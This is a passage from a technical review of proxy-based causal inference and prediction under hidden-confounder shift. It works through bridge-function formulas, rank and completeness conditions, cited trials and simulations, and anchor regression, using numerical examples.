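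The problem can arise even in randomised trials, where random assignment removes confounding. Xu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Regression-Based Proximal Reconciliation of Conflicting Trials with Unmeasured Effect Modifiers*, study two trials of a drug meant to prevent repeated preterm birth. In the Meis trial, the drug lowered the rate of preterm birth by 18.6 percentage points. In PROLONG, the rate was 1.2 points higher with the drug than with placebo (95% confidence interval −3.0 to 5.3). The leading hypothesis is that women in Meis had a higher baseline risk and that the drug helps such women more. Both estimates could then be correct for their own populations. Chance, dropout and poor adherence are other possible explanations, and the trials also used different cut-offs for preterm birth (37 weeks in Meis and 35 in PROLONG).

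### A formula for the target effect

*Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues, 2025) shows how to find the target effect from data on X, the proxy W and the outcome Y in several source domains, but only W in the target. In the main setting, all variables are discrete and the domain index E affects only U. W is independent of X within each group, but it may affect Y.

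Let P(W | E, x) be the matrix with one column for each source domain, containing the proxy's probabilities among cases with X = x. Let P(y | E, x) be the row of outcome rates for the same cases, and Q(W) the column of proxy probabilities in the target. Their theorem is

q(y | do(x)) = P(y | E, x) P(W | E, x)⁺ Q(W)

The symbol ⁺ denotes the right pseudoinverse. For a matrix M with linearly independent rows, M⁺ = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹, so MM⁺ is the identity matrix. If there are as many sources as proxy values, the pseudoinverse is the ordinary inverse.

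The derivation has four steps:

1. **Split both source quantities by group.** P(y | E, x) = P(y | U, x) P(U | E, x), and P(W | E, x) = P(W | U) P(U | E, x).
2. **Eliminate the group probabilities.** If P(W | U) is invertible, the second equation gives P(U | E, x) = P(W | U)⁻¹ P(W | E, x). Substituting this into the first gives P(y | E, x) = P(y | U, x) P(W | U)⁻¹ P(W | E, x).
3. **Isolate the part that is the same in every domain.** Multiplying on the right by P(W | E, x)⁺ gives P(y | E, x) P(W | E, x)⁺ = P(y | U, x) P(W | U)⁻¹.
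4. **Move to the target.** Now multiply by Q(W), which equals P(W | U) Q(U). The matrix P(W | U) cancels and leaves P(y | U, x) Q(U), which is q(y | do(x)).

The row of numbers in step 3 is the bridge function for several sources from section 4.

### Prediction and intervention from the same bridge

At X = 1, the bridge values in the binary example are 0.1 for W = 0 and 1.1 for W = 1. They answer two questions about the target:

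| Question | Patients who supply the proxy values | Share with W = 1 | Answer | Data needed from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the risk for a patient who has X = 1? | Those with X = 1 | 0.784 | 0.884 | W and X for the same patients |
| What would the risk be if everyone had X = 1? | All patients | 0.74 | 0.84 | W only |

The answers differ because group 1 makes up 97% of the target patients with X = 1 but 90% of all target patients.

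Estimating the causal effect requires less target data than predicting outcomes. In the diabetes example, hospital Q could estimate the effect of poor blood-sugar control from a survey of where its patients live, without access to their medical records. To predict individual outcomes, it would have to link the survey to the records. Either way, the source hospitals must supply the full data on X, W and Y.

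Between X = 0 and X = 1, the predicted risk in the target rises by 0.507, from 0.377 to 0.884, while the causal effect is only 0.38. A hospital that used its predictor to estimate the benefit of moving everyone from X = 1 to X = 0 would overstate the benefit by a third. Using the interventional values for prediction would underestimate the risk for patients with X = 1 and overestimate it for those with X = 0.

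An analyst who observed X, W and Y in the target would still need a bridge. Adjusting for the proxy as if it were the confounder means averaging the risks at each value of W over the target's proxy distribution. At X = 1 this gives 0.881, much closer to the confounded value of 0.884 than to the true 0.84, because within each level of the noisy proxy, patients with X = 1 are still more likely than the others to belong to group 1.

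### The rank condition

Step 2 requires P(W | U) to be invertible. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that, for every x, the rank of P(W | E, x) is at least the number of hidden groups. This assumption implies the requirements on proxy values and source domains from section 4. If the proxy has more values than necessary, the analyst can merge some without losing rank.

Their counterexample shows what can go wrong. Three groups have these proxy probabilities and outcome probabilities at the chosen x:

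| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proxy value | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Second proxy value | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Third proxy value | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Outcome probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The proxy distribution in group 1 is exactly 30% of the one in group 2 plus 70% of the one in group 3, so replacing some members of group 1 with members of groups 2 and 3 in those proportions would not change the proxy data. For example, two possible targets with group shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17 both give proxy probabilities of 0.248, 0.496 and 0.256. The source data are also the same, but the interventional probability is 0.39 in the first target and 0.367 in the second.

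Other group shares fit the same data and can give any value between about 0.25 and 0.42. The rank condition's failure matters here because the outcome probability is 0.5 in group 1 but 0.27 in the matching blend of groups 2 and 3. If it were also 0.27 in group 1, every target with these proxy data would have the same answer. So the rank condition is necessary for a formula that works for all outcome probabilities, though the answer can sometimes be unique without it.

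Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues use the condition number of P(W | E, x) to check whether the matrix is close to losing rank. This number is an upper bound on how much solving equations with the matrix can magnify relative errors. At X = 1 in the binary example, it is about 3.4, but it would be 8.8 if group 1 made up 20% of the second source instead of 50%. As with the invertibility check in section 4, a low condition number does not rule out additional groups.

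### Two estimators and their confidence intervals

The simpler of the two estimators that Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues propose, the reduced estimator, puts observed frequencies into the formula. Because these frequencies are averages over the sample, their errors are approximately normal in large samples, and so is the error of the estimate. A 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 σ̂/√n, with σ̂² = gᵀΣ̂g

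Here n is the total number of cases, Σ̂ is the estimated covariance matrix of the indicator variables behind the frequencies, and g contains the derivatives of the formula with respect to each frequency. When sampling error puts the estimate or an end of the interval below 0 or above 1, Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues set it to 0 or 1, respectively.

Their causal estimator models the hidden groups explicitly. It uses maximum likelihood to choose the group shares in each domain, the distributions of W and X in each group, and the outcome probabilities given U, W and X. It then calculates

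q(y | do(x)) = Σ_u Σ_w p(y | u, w, x) p(w | u) q(u)

The data do not determine all of these parameters. The estimate still converges to the right value under the rank condition, because parameter values that imply the same observed distributions also imply the same effect. Different divisions into groups gave the same prediction in section 3 for the same reason.

#### Simulations

Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues tested the estimators on models whose probabilities they drew at random. They used 25 models, with five datasets from each, two source domains and 20,000 cases in total. The average absolute error was 0.040 for the causal estimator and 0.058 for the reduced one, whereas 20,000 outcomes observed under the intervention itself would give an average error of about 0.003. Some of the large errors came from models with high condition numbers. With a third source and 25,000 cases, which kept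 the sample per domain roughly constant, both average errors fell to about 0.025.

Both estimators also had smaller errors than methods that ignored the confounder or adjusted for W as if it were U, even when those methods had X and Y from the target. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues limited this comparison to models in which confounding changed the answer by more than 0.1. The confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, came slightly closer to the intended coverage rate but were wider.

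### A test with hotel rankings

Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues used data from the travel site Expedia to compare the estimators' results with a real experiment. They wanted to know how a hotel's position in the search results (X) affects whether a user clicks on it (Y). Each hotel was a domain, and its price, divided into five ranges, was the proxy. The estimators used data from searches in which Expedia's algorithm ranked the hotels. In other searches the order was random, which gave a direct estimate of the effect.

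There were 25 source hotels and 18 target hotels. The table shows the average absolute difference from the experimental estimate of the probability that a hotel would be clicked if it were placed first.

| Method | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Reduced estimator | 0.044 |
| No adjustment, source hotels | 0.051 |
| Adjustment for price, source hotels | 0.053 |
| Adjustment for price, target hotel | 0.075 |
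| No adjustment, target hotel | 0.080 |

The reduced estimator came closest to the experimental estimates, but its error was only 0.007 lower than that of the unadjusted source click rate (0.044 versus 0.051). The experimental estimates are also noisy. Target hotels had to appear in at least 1,500 randomly ordered searches. If every search listed 40 hotels, a hotel with 1,500 appearances would have come first about 38 times. A click rate of 20% measured on 38 searches has a standard error of about six percentage points, so 18 such comparisons are hardly enough to tell the two errors apart.

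For every target hotel, the reduced estimator's confidence interval overlapped the experimental one, but so did the interval from the target hotel's unadjusted click rate. The reduced estimator's intervals were somewhat shorter, with a median length of 0.14 against 0.17. A second analysis covered one hotel at positions 1 to 20. The reduced estimator's intervals overlapped the experimental ones at every position that had an experimental interval. Both methods found that positions 1 and 3 raised the click probability above the hotel's average.

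The assumptions are also doubtful. The method lets price affect clicks, but price can affect position only through U, and a ranking algorithm may well use price directly. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues suggest distance to the city centre and the services a hotel offers as examples of U. These differ between hotels but hardly vary for any one hotel, so they can do little to confound its position and clicks. A confounder for a single hotel would have to vary between searches, as the type of traveller does.

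### Extra covariates and domains that act on X

If X and Y also have observed common causes Z, such as age, the theorem holds separately at each value of Z:

q(y | do(x), z) = P(y | E, x, z) P(W | E, x, z)⁺ Q(W | z)

Averaging over the target's distribution of Z gives the effect for the whole population. The analyst now needs both W and Z from the target, and the rank condition must hold for every combination of x and z. Each additional covariate divides the source data into smaller cells, which makes the matrices harder to estimate.

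The domain may also influence X directly, as when hospitals follow different treatment policies. This goes beyond latent shift because p(X | U) changes between domains. The derivation still works because it compares only cases with the same x, and the group probabilities P(U | E, x) may differ between domains for any reason. The same argument applies to the predictive value if the analyst observes W and X together in the target. If hospital Q assigned X at random, the proxy would have the same distribution among patients with X = 1 as in the whole population, and both answers would be 0.84.

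However, the domain must not directly affect W or Y. If housing were cheaper around Q than around P, patients with the same income would live in different kinds of area, so where patients live would be a poor proxy for income.

The theorem also allows X and Y to be continuous, but U must still be discrete. The analyst can divide a continuous proxy into intervals as long as the resulting matrix satisfies the rank condition.

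### Transferring results from a single trial

With only one source population, a second proxy can replace the domain index. *Proximal indirect comparison* (Su, Rytgaard and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to transfer a treatment effect from one randomised trial to the population of another. The second proxy must be related to U but have no direct effect on the outcome or on W. Its values then correspond to different mixes of the hidden groups, as the source domains did before. The target trial needs to record only W and the ordinary covariates.

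Because the treatment is randomised, Su and colleagues can fit the bridge directly to the treatment effect. They divide each treated patient's outcome by the probability of treatment, and each control patient's outcome by minus the probability of being a control. The average of these transformed outcomes is the treatment effect. A bridge for the effect does not have to account for hidden causes that change the outcome by the same amount with and without treatment, so it can work with less informative proxies. Su and colleagues also use the second proxy to weight the source patients so that they resemble the target population. The estimate that combines the bridge and the weights is consistent if either is correct.

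The method was applied to two weight-loss trials in adults with type 2 diabetes. SCALE compared liraglutide with placebo, and STEP-2, five to six years later, compared semaglutide with placebo. The aim was to estimate the effect of liraglutide in the STEP-2 population, allowing for unmeasured social conditions. Measures of blood sugar and insulin served as the proxy W, and cholesterol and triglycerides served as the second proxy. Standard adjustment for observed covariates gave an estimated weight loss of 3.62 kg relative to placebo at week 44, and the proxy method gave 3.18 kg.

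The 95% confidence intervals, 2.51 to 4.72 kg and 2.21 to 4.16 kg, overlap so much that the data barely distinguish the two estimates. STEP-2 had no liraglutide group to check them against, and 44% of the placebo patients in SCALE had no usable weight at week 44. The lower estimate makes semaglutide look better by comparison. Novo Nordisk, which makes both drugs, employs one of the four researchers and funded another through a research gift.

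The preterm-birth trials allow a better check because both tested the same drug. Xu and colleagues used linear models with two proxies to transfer the drug's effect on the length of pregnancy from each trial to the other. They assumed the hidden modifier was the length of the cervix, because a short cervix is a known risk factor for preterm birth.

The effect transferred from PROLONG to Meis was a gain of 0.91 weeks when W was the number of earlier preterm births and the second proxy was the timing of the earlier preterm birth. The effect observed in Meis was close, at 1.09 weeks, but the confidence interval for the transferred effect ran from a loss of 1.18 weeks to a gain of 2.99. When W was the timing of the earlier birth and the second proxy was body-mass index, the transferred effect was a loss of 0.40 weeks. The hypothesis that women with the same covariates and the same value of the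 hidden modifier would benefit equally in both trials was rejected in the second analysis (p = 0.022) but not in the first (p = 0.207). Xu and colleagues suspect that the proxies in both analyses are weak. PROLONG measured cervical length in 73% of its participants, but Meis did not measure it.

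## What proxies cannot recover

A weak proxy makes estimates imprecise, as in the preterm-birth trials, but a larger sample reduces that problem. However, if two different mixes of hidden groups produce exactly the same observed data, no sample is large enough to distinguish them. The completeness assumption excludes such cases, and every proxy method in sections 3 to 5 relies on some version of it.

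### Completeness in matrices

The matrix P(W | U) has one column for each hidden group, containing the proxy's probabilities in that group. If the group shares change by a vector d, the proxy's distribution changes by P(W | U)d, so the change is invisible when this product is zero. The proxy therefore reveals every change only if the columns are linearly independent, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. The columns in the binary example, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), are independent. A two-valued proxy cannot have three independent columns, so it cannot reveal every change among three groups.

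A second condition concerns the variety within the source data. At a given value of the concept,

P(W | X, c) = P(W | U) P(U | X, c)

The last matrix, P(U | X, c), has one column for each x, which gives the mix of groups among patients with that x. Its rows must be linearly independent, so there must be at least as many linearly independent mixes as there are groups. With several sources and no concept, the mix must vary enough across sources instead, and P(U | E, x) replaces P(U | X, c). Miao and colleagues note that when the proxy, the confounder and the variable across which the mix varies all have k values, the observed matrix is invertible exactly when both conditions hold.

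In section 4, the first condition ensured that a bridge exists, and the second ruled out bridges that fit the source but fail in the target.

### Completeness for continuous variables

When U is continuous, a function g(U) replaces the vector. The second condition becomes

if E[g(U) | x, c] = 0 for every x, then g = 0

In other words, no nonzero function of U averages to zero in every mix the source contains. Miao and colleagues point out that many common models, including exponential and location-scale families, satisfy conditions of this kind.

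Even when completeness holds, a change in the distribution of U can be almost undetectable from its proxy W. Suppose W equals U plus standard normal noise, and the density of U gains a ripple proportional to cos(4u). The ripple also appears in the density of W, but multiplied by e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. Detecting it would take more than ten million cases. A slightly different noise distribution could remove the ripple from W entirely, violating completeness, and no realistic sample would distinguish that noise from normal noise.

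### The confounder, its distribution and the predictor

An analyst might want to recover each patient's value of U, the joint distribution of U and the observed variables, or only the target predictor. These aims require different assumptions.

| Aim | Assumptions besides latent shift and positivity | Data needed from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Each patient's value of U | The observed variables determine U | The same variables for each patient |
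| The distribution of U and the observed variables, up to relabelling | U is discrete, with no more values than X or W; X, W and Y are independent given U and C, and W is independent of C given U; the matrices have full rank; the groups have different risks | None |
| The target predictor, from a bridge | W is independent of X and C given U; Y is independent of X given U and C; completeness holds; a bridge exists | X, W and C |

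The first aim usually cannot be achieved. In the binary example, the patients most likely to belong to group 1 are those for whom X, C, W and Y all equal 1, yet 16% of such patients in the source belong to group 0. Data from more patients would make the estimate of this percentage more precise but would not show which of them belong to group 0.

For the second aim, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that the source data determine every distribution involving U, except for which label belongs to which group. Miao and colleagues relate results of this kind to latent class analysis, where three independent proxies are enough to identify the whole model. Here X, W and Y serve as the three proxies when the concept is held fixed. Prashant and colleagues use a proxy without a concept, so they have to assume that each group has some members whose group is nearly unmistakable.

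For the third aim, Tsai and colleagues argue that recovering the distribution of U is often unnecessary, and that doing so requires strict assumptions and can be difficult even when they hold.

### Arrows that break the proofs

These independence assumptions correspond to arrows missing from the causal graph. The table shows what happens if one of those arrows is present after all.

| Extra arrow | Eigendecomposition | Bridge with a concept | Bridge with several sources |
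|---|---|---|---|
| From X to Y, bypassing C | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Between W and X, in either direction | Fails | Fails | Works |
| From W to Y | Fails | Works | Works |

The concept bridge can give wrong predictions when X affects Y directly. Suppose that in the binary example X = 1 adds 5 percentage points to the risk, whatever the group and the concept. The target predictor then rises from 0.884 to 0.934 at X = 1 and stays at 0.377 at X = 0. But the bridge equation assumes that, at a given C, X and Y are linked only through the hidden group U, so the extra 5 points enter the bridge as an effect of U. The error grows in the target because group 1 is much more common there. The bridge predicts 1.05 at X = 1 and 0.50 at X = 0, each about 12 points too high. A bridge based on several sources avoids this problem because X is one of its inputs.

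An arrow between W and X distorts the proxy instead. Suppose W = 1 is 5 percentage points more likely in each group when X = 1, at both hospitals. Part of the difference in W between patients with X = 0 and X = 1 then doesn't come from U. The concept bridge predicts 0.79 at X = 1 and 0.32 at X = 0, compared with true values of 0.88 and 0.38. A bridge based on several sources avoids this problem too, because it compares only patients with the same x, and among them the relation between W and U is the same at every hospital.

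Both bridges still work when there is an arrow from W to Y, for the reason given in section 4. But Miao and colleagues explain that this arrow generally leaves p(W | U) unidentified, and the eigendecomposition depends on that distribution.

Suppose W = 1 raises the risk by 20 points within each group, while each group's average risk at a given C stays the same. At C = 1, the eigendecomposition gives proxy rates of 85% and 15% instead of 80% and 20%. The later steps of the algorithm put the target share of group 1 at 150%. If the analyst caps this share at 100%, the predicted risks are 0.95 at X = 1 and 0.71 at X = 0. The prediction at X = 0 is almost twice the true value.

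If the outcome influenced the proxy instead, as when people with complications move closer to a hospital, the eigendecomposition would fail but both bridges could still predict correctly. The formula for the causal effect in section 5, however, fails if W is linked to X within a group, whether directly or through Y, because it averages the bridge over patients with different x.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also consider dropping the concept or the proxy. Earlier work on causal effects with a single proxy and no concept required observing U in part of the population or knowing p(W | U), or else gave only bounds based on a prior. Without a proxy, causal effects are not identified in general. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that their condition on the proxy is necessary for recovering p(W | U).

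### A continuous confounder and a finite number of sources

With several sources and no concept, a continuous confounder creates a problem that no finite number of sources can solve. Tsai and colleagues show this with a confounder that takes values between −π and π. At a given x, its density in source r is

p(u | x, r) = (1 + cos(ru)) / 2π, for r = 1, …, k

Suppose that a candidate bridge misses the true mean outcome at each u by

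g(u) = cos((k + 1)u)

The product of two cosines with different frequencies averages to zero, so this error averages to zero in all k sources and the candidate bridge fits every source perfectly. But in a new domain with r = k + 1, its average error is 1/2.

Adding that domain to the sources would reveal this error but not an error of cos((k + 2)u). Each source gives one equation about the error at a given x, but a function of a continuous variable has infinitely many degrees of freedom. Completeness across the sources therefore fails at every x, however many sources there are. The concept version can avoid this because a continuous X provides infinitely many mixes within a single source.

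Smoothness limits the error. If g can change by at most L per unit of u, an error of this form is at most L/(k + 1) in size, and the average error in the new domain is at most L/(2(k + 1)). Doubling the number of sources then roughly halves the worst-case error. Tsai and colleagues expect the error to shrink in this way under suitable smoothness assumptions, but leave the rate for future work. In the section 4 simulation where two sources were enough for a continuous confounder, a very simple bridge existed.

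### What the data can reveal about the assumptions

An analyst can sometimes detect a false assumption. In the example where W affects Y, the eigendecomposition gives proxy rates of 85% and 15% at C = 1 but 88% and 12% at C = 0. The proxy's distribution within a group should not depend on C, so the difference shows that at least one assumption is false. Extra sources provide a similar check for the bridge. In the binary example, a third source should fall on the line through the first two.

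Agreement with the source data doesn't confirm the assumptions. In the binary example, a concept bridge fits that data exactly even if X has a direct effect on Y, because there are as many unknowns as equations.

When proxies can't identify the effect of X on Y, they can still be used to test whether X has any effect within the hidden groups. Miao and colleagues devised such a test. Suppose there are three groups, a three-valued proxy, a two-valued X and two sources. Two sources cannot supply three independent mixes of the groups at each x, so the causal effect is not identified. But if X had no effect in any group, a single function of the proxy, h(w), would reproduce the outcome rates in all four combinations of X and source. That gives four equations for the three unknown values of h. If no h fits all four to within sampling error, that is evidence of an effect, provided that the proxy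 assumptions hold and the four proxy distributions have rank three.

### Hidden groups with the same proxy distribution

Rahiminasab and colleagues try to identify the target predictor with proxies that cannot distinguish some values of U. They place all values of U with the same proxy distribution in one class, which they call a latent equivalent class. The proxy's distribution is then a mixture over classes:

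p(w | x, e) = Σ_j π_j(x, e) p_j(w)

Here p_j(w) is the distribution that all members of class j share, and π_j(x, e) is the probability that a case with features x in domain e belongs to that class.

Their rank condition requires the matrix Π(x), which has one row for each source and one column for each class, to have rank equal to the number of classes. The distributions p_j must also be linearly independent, which excludes the example in section 5 where one group's proxy distribution was a blend of two others. These are the two matrix conditions from the start of this section, with classes in place of groups.

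The first theorem is that the rank condition is weaker than completeness. The proof uses two hidden values in the same class that are equally likely at every x in every domain. A function equal to 1 at one value, −1 at the other and 0 elsewhere always averages to zero, so completeness fails. The total probability of the class can still vary between domains, so the rank condition can hold.

According to the second theorem, at least one bridge fits all the sources. Many may fit, and any two of them differ by a function whose average over the proxy is zero in every source.

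The third concerns the target. Because Π(x) has full rank, the target's class probabilities are a weighted sum of those in the sources:

π(x, target) = Σ_e γ_e(x) π(x, e)

Two bridges with the same average in every source also have the same average in the target, even when some of the weights γ_e(x) are negative. Rahiminasab and colleagues conclude that the target predictor is identified.

#### A test with three groups

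The proof shows that all the bridges give the same prediction, but not that this prediction is correct. For example, there might be three groups, a, b and c. Among cases with one particular x, the proxy equals 1 with probability 0.2 in groups a and b and 0.8 in group c, so a and b form one class. The mean outcomes for these cases are 0.1 in a, 0.7 in b and 0.9 in c.

| Domain | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c | Share with W = 1 | True mean outcome | Bridge prediction |
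|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First source | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Second source | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Target with the same balance of a and b | 45% | 15% | 40% | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Target with more of b | 15% | 45% | 40% | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The class probabilities in the two sources are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), which are linearly independent, so the rank condition holds. The only bridge that fits both sources has values of 0.033 at W = 0 and 1.117 at W = 1. It gives the right answer for the first target and is 18 points too low for the second. The two targets have the same proxy distribution, so no method that uses only the proxy at this x can be right for both. Even if the analyst knew the three group means, they could learn from the proxy data only that a and b together make up 60% of the target, so the mean outcome could be anywhere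 from 0.42 to 0.78.

The missing condition is that the mean outcome of each class at a given x,

E[Y | x, U in class j]

must be the same in the target as in the sources. One way to satisfy it is for all members of a class to have the same mean outcome at that x. The other is for their relative shares within the class to stay constant. Treating a and b as one group is harmless only if the merged group still satisfies the latent shift assumption, at least for its mean outcome. The two equally likely values in the proof of the first theorem satisfy this condition, because their relative shares never change.

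The assumptions of Rahiminasab and colleagues do not guarantee it. They require p(Y | X, U) and p(W | U) to be the same in every domain, as they are in the example. Rahiminasab and colleagues also assume compatibility, meaning that some set of class means reproduces the outcome means, but their proof applies this assumption only to the source domains. When there are as many sources as classes and the matrix has full rank, such class means always exist, so the assumption excludes nothing. They do warn that no valid bridge exists if all the relevant variation in U lies within one class. But in the three-group example, a function fits both sources perfectly, and the analyst sees no sign of a problem.

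Additional sources help only if the ratio of a to b differs among them. Suppose the second source had 10% in a and 30% in b. The fitted bridge would imply a mean outcome of 1.14 in group c, and a third source would probably not fit the same line. If every source has a 3:1 ratio of a to b, the fit stays perfect no matter how many sources there are, but the target can still have a different ratio.

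#### The singular-value diagnostic

Rahiminasab and colleagues suggest checking the rank condition by estimating the proxy's conditional mean embedding in each domain (its average features at a given x) and stacking the results in a matrix. The effective rank is the number of singular values clearly above zero, and it shows how many independent mixes of classes the domains contain.

In the test with a discrete proxy, finer categories raised the effective rank, as we would expect when a proxy distinguishes more values of U. But the rank cannot exceed the number of domains, so with two sources and a target it is at most three, however many classes the proxy has.

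The diagnostic also can't detect changes within a class. In the three-group example, the matrix of proxy probabilities for the two sources has singular values of about 1.01 and 0.24, both well above zero. The matrix is the same whichever target is added, although the bridge is correct for only one of them.

### Choosing which proxies and outcomes to collect

Rahiminasab and colleagues build on these theorems with a method called proximal quasi-Bayesian active learning (PQAL). It starts with labelled source data and a pool of cases with only X and the domain recorded. In each round, the analyst obtains the proxy for three cases from the pool and both the proxy and the outcome for two more.

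After a random first round, the method selects the cases where the proxy's embedding is most uncertain:

σ²(x, e) = k(x, x)k(e, e) − vᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹v

The vector v contains the similarities between the candidate and the n cases already selected from its domain, K contains the similarities among those cases, and λ is the ridge regression penalty. The uncertainty is high when few selected cases resemble the candidate.

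A fourth theorem states that this rule finds as many independent proxy distributions as the pool contains, provided they are far enough apart to distinguish. The theorem assumes that uncertainty is low when a candidate's embedding is a combination of those already found, and high when it is far from any such combination. But the uncertainty formula depends only on x and e, not on proxy values, so a new hospital with the same proxy distribution as an old one would still look uncertain until someone sampled it. The rule is therefore best seen as a way to spread queries over unfamiliar features and domains. In tests on two synthetic datasets, it led to smaller errors than choosing at random, balancing the domains or choosing cases with typical features.

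The method then uses the labelled target cases to adjust the source bridge. The new bridge has to fit the source cases and the labelled target cases, give similar predictions for similar target cases, and stay close to the original. The two fitting terms use each case's own proxy value rather than its expected proxy features. Fitting source data this way produces an ordinary regression on the proxy, which depends on the source's mix of groups (Section 4). The same kind of regression is harmless for target cases, because averaging the target's own regression of Y on W and X over the target's proxy values gives the target predictor without requiring completeness or a bridge.

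The target labels therefore add information that the theorem does not use, because they reflect the balance of groups within each class. If an analyst in the three-group example had 24 labelled cases from the second target, all with the same x and a yes-or-no outcome, the mean outcome would have a standard error of about 0.09. That might be precise enough to detect an error of 0.18. If the 24 cases were spread over many values of x, the estimate at each value would be much less precise.

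### Results with imperfect proxies

Rahiminasab and colleagues tested PQAL on five datasets, with 35 cases from each of two sources and a budget of 60 queries. If the budget counts individual cases, 24 of them came with outcomes. The table gives the mean squared error in the target at the largest shift.

| Dataset | PQAL | Source bridge with target proxies | Few-shot ERM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
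| Dataset 1, continuous proxy | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Dataset 2, discrete proxy | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| dSprites images | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.26 | 0.45 |
| Infant health records | 0.067 | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.066 |
| US survey records | 0.132 | 0.150 | 0.158 | 0.128 |

The second column shows results for the method of Tsai and colleagues, which uses no target outcomes. Few-shot ERM trains a neural network on the source cases and a few labelled target cases, without the proxy. The oracle has labels for the whole target pool. The method of Prashant and colleagues, which requires a discrete proxy, had an error of 0.47 on Dataset 2. Apart from the oracle, PQAL had the lowest error at every shift except the smallest, where few-shot ERM or the bridge method was slightly better on three of the five datasets.

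The experiments do not test the theorem, because the rank condition fails in all of them. With two sources, the condition can hold for at most two classes. The proxy in Dataset 2 has four values and divides U into four classes. In the other datasets, the proxy is a sine or cosine of U plus noise, and the wave completes four cycles over the range of U. This gives infinitely many classes, most of which contain eight values of U. The outcome also varies within the classes.

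Dataset 1 is simple enough to work out what the errors mean. The features are standard normal, the outcome is Y = (2U − 1)X, and the target predictor is a straight line whose slope depends only on the mean of U. That mean is about 0.34 in the sources and 0.8 in the target that differs most from them. The smallest possible error on that target is 0.18. Always predicting zero would give 0.54, and using the slope that fits the sources best would give about 1.02. PQAL's error of 0.40 is better than that of predicting zero, but few-shot ERM's is worse. The bridge without target labels does slightly worse than no adaptation.

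The two sources in this dataset have almost the same mean of U, 0.33 and 0.35, so 70 source cases could hardly determine a bridge. Most of PQAL's advantage at large shifts therefore probably comes from the target labels. A fairer test would give the bridge method the same labels or run PQAL without them. Few-shot ERM has target labels, but it differs from PQAL in its model, its lack of a proxy and how it selects cases.

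None of the five datasets contains a naturally occurring hidden confounder. In Datasets 1 and 2, X does not depend on U, so U changes the effect of X without confounding it. In dSprites, U is the angle of the shape in the image. Unless noise hides the angle, X nearly determines U, and a shift in U then does little harm to the best source predictor, as section 2 showed. The infant health and survey data have real features and real domains, such as birth-weight groups and US states, but Rahiminasab and colleagues simulated U, W and Y.

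## Robust prediction when the target cannot be observed

Sometimes an analyst has to finish a model before any data from the target exist, for example because the new hospital has not opened yet. The target predictor then cannot be estimated, because there are no data on how U will shift. The analyst can instead specify a set of possible shifts and use the minimax predictor, which has the smallest worst-case error over that set.

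### How the set of shifts decides the answer

Suppose that in the binary example we know the risks in each group and that group 1 makes up 10% of the source, but we don't know group 1's share of the target. The best predictor depends on the range of target shares we want to guard against.

| Shares of group 1 in the set | Prediction at X = 0 | Prediction at X = 1 | Error in the source | Worst error in the set | Error if the share is 90% |
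|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% only | 0.111 | 0.485 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.273 |
| 10% to 30% | 0.139 | 0.679 | 0.148 | 0.157 | 0.183 |
| 10% to 90% | 0.168 | 0.759 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

In the second row, the worst case is a share of 30%, and the robust predictor is the target predictor for that share. In the third row, the robust predictor is the target predictor for a share of about 45%. This predictor has the same error in both groups, so its error does not depend on the mix, and widening the set to all shares from 0% to 100% would not change the predictor. Its error in the source is 0.160, compared with 0.138 for the source model, but it has a much lower error than the source model if group 1 grows to 90%. With proxy data from that target, an analyst could have reached an error of 0.137.

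This calculation uses the group risks, which an analyst who never observes U does not have. The methods below instead define their sets using observable quantities.

### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) defines the set through an observed variable A, the anchor. The anchor influences the system, but nothing in the system influences it. It might be the date, an experimental batch or the domain index E. The analyst needs A only during training.

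For a slope β, let R = Y − βX be the residual, and let P_A R be the best linear prediction of R from A. Anchor regression chooses β to minimise

E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ E[(P_A R)²]

With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that A can predict. To fit the model, the analyst splits X and Y each into the part that A predicts and the remainder, multiplies the predicted part by √γ, adds the remainder back, and runs least squares.

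The linear example shows why this protects against shifts in U. Suppose U is the sum of A and an independent remainder, each with variance 1/2, and A affects nothing else directly. The residual of slope 1 + k contains (1 − k)U, of which A predicts (1 − k)A. The objective is therefore

1 + (1 − k)²(1 + γ)/2 + k²

This is the error formula from section 2 for a target where U has mean square (1 + γ)/2. The analyst can compute it from source data alone, without observing U or knowing any of the coefficients.

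The general theorem covers linear models with any number of features and hidden variables. In a shifted domain, a vector v replaces A's direct contribution to X, Y and the hidden variables. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for every slope, the objective equals the largest squared error over all shifts with

vvᵀ ≼ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ

The matrix M contains the strength of A's direct effect on each variable, and ≼ means that the right-hand side minus the left-hand side has no negative eigenvalues. A shift may be up to √γ times as large as A's typical contribution in the source, but only in directions in which A already moves the system. If A affects U, the set includes shifts in U.

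| γ | Largest mean square of U in the set | Slope | Error in the source | Error if the mean square is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.625 | 2.125 |
| 17 | 9 | 1.9 | 1.82 | 1.9 |
| No limit | No limit | 2 | 2 | 2 |

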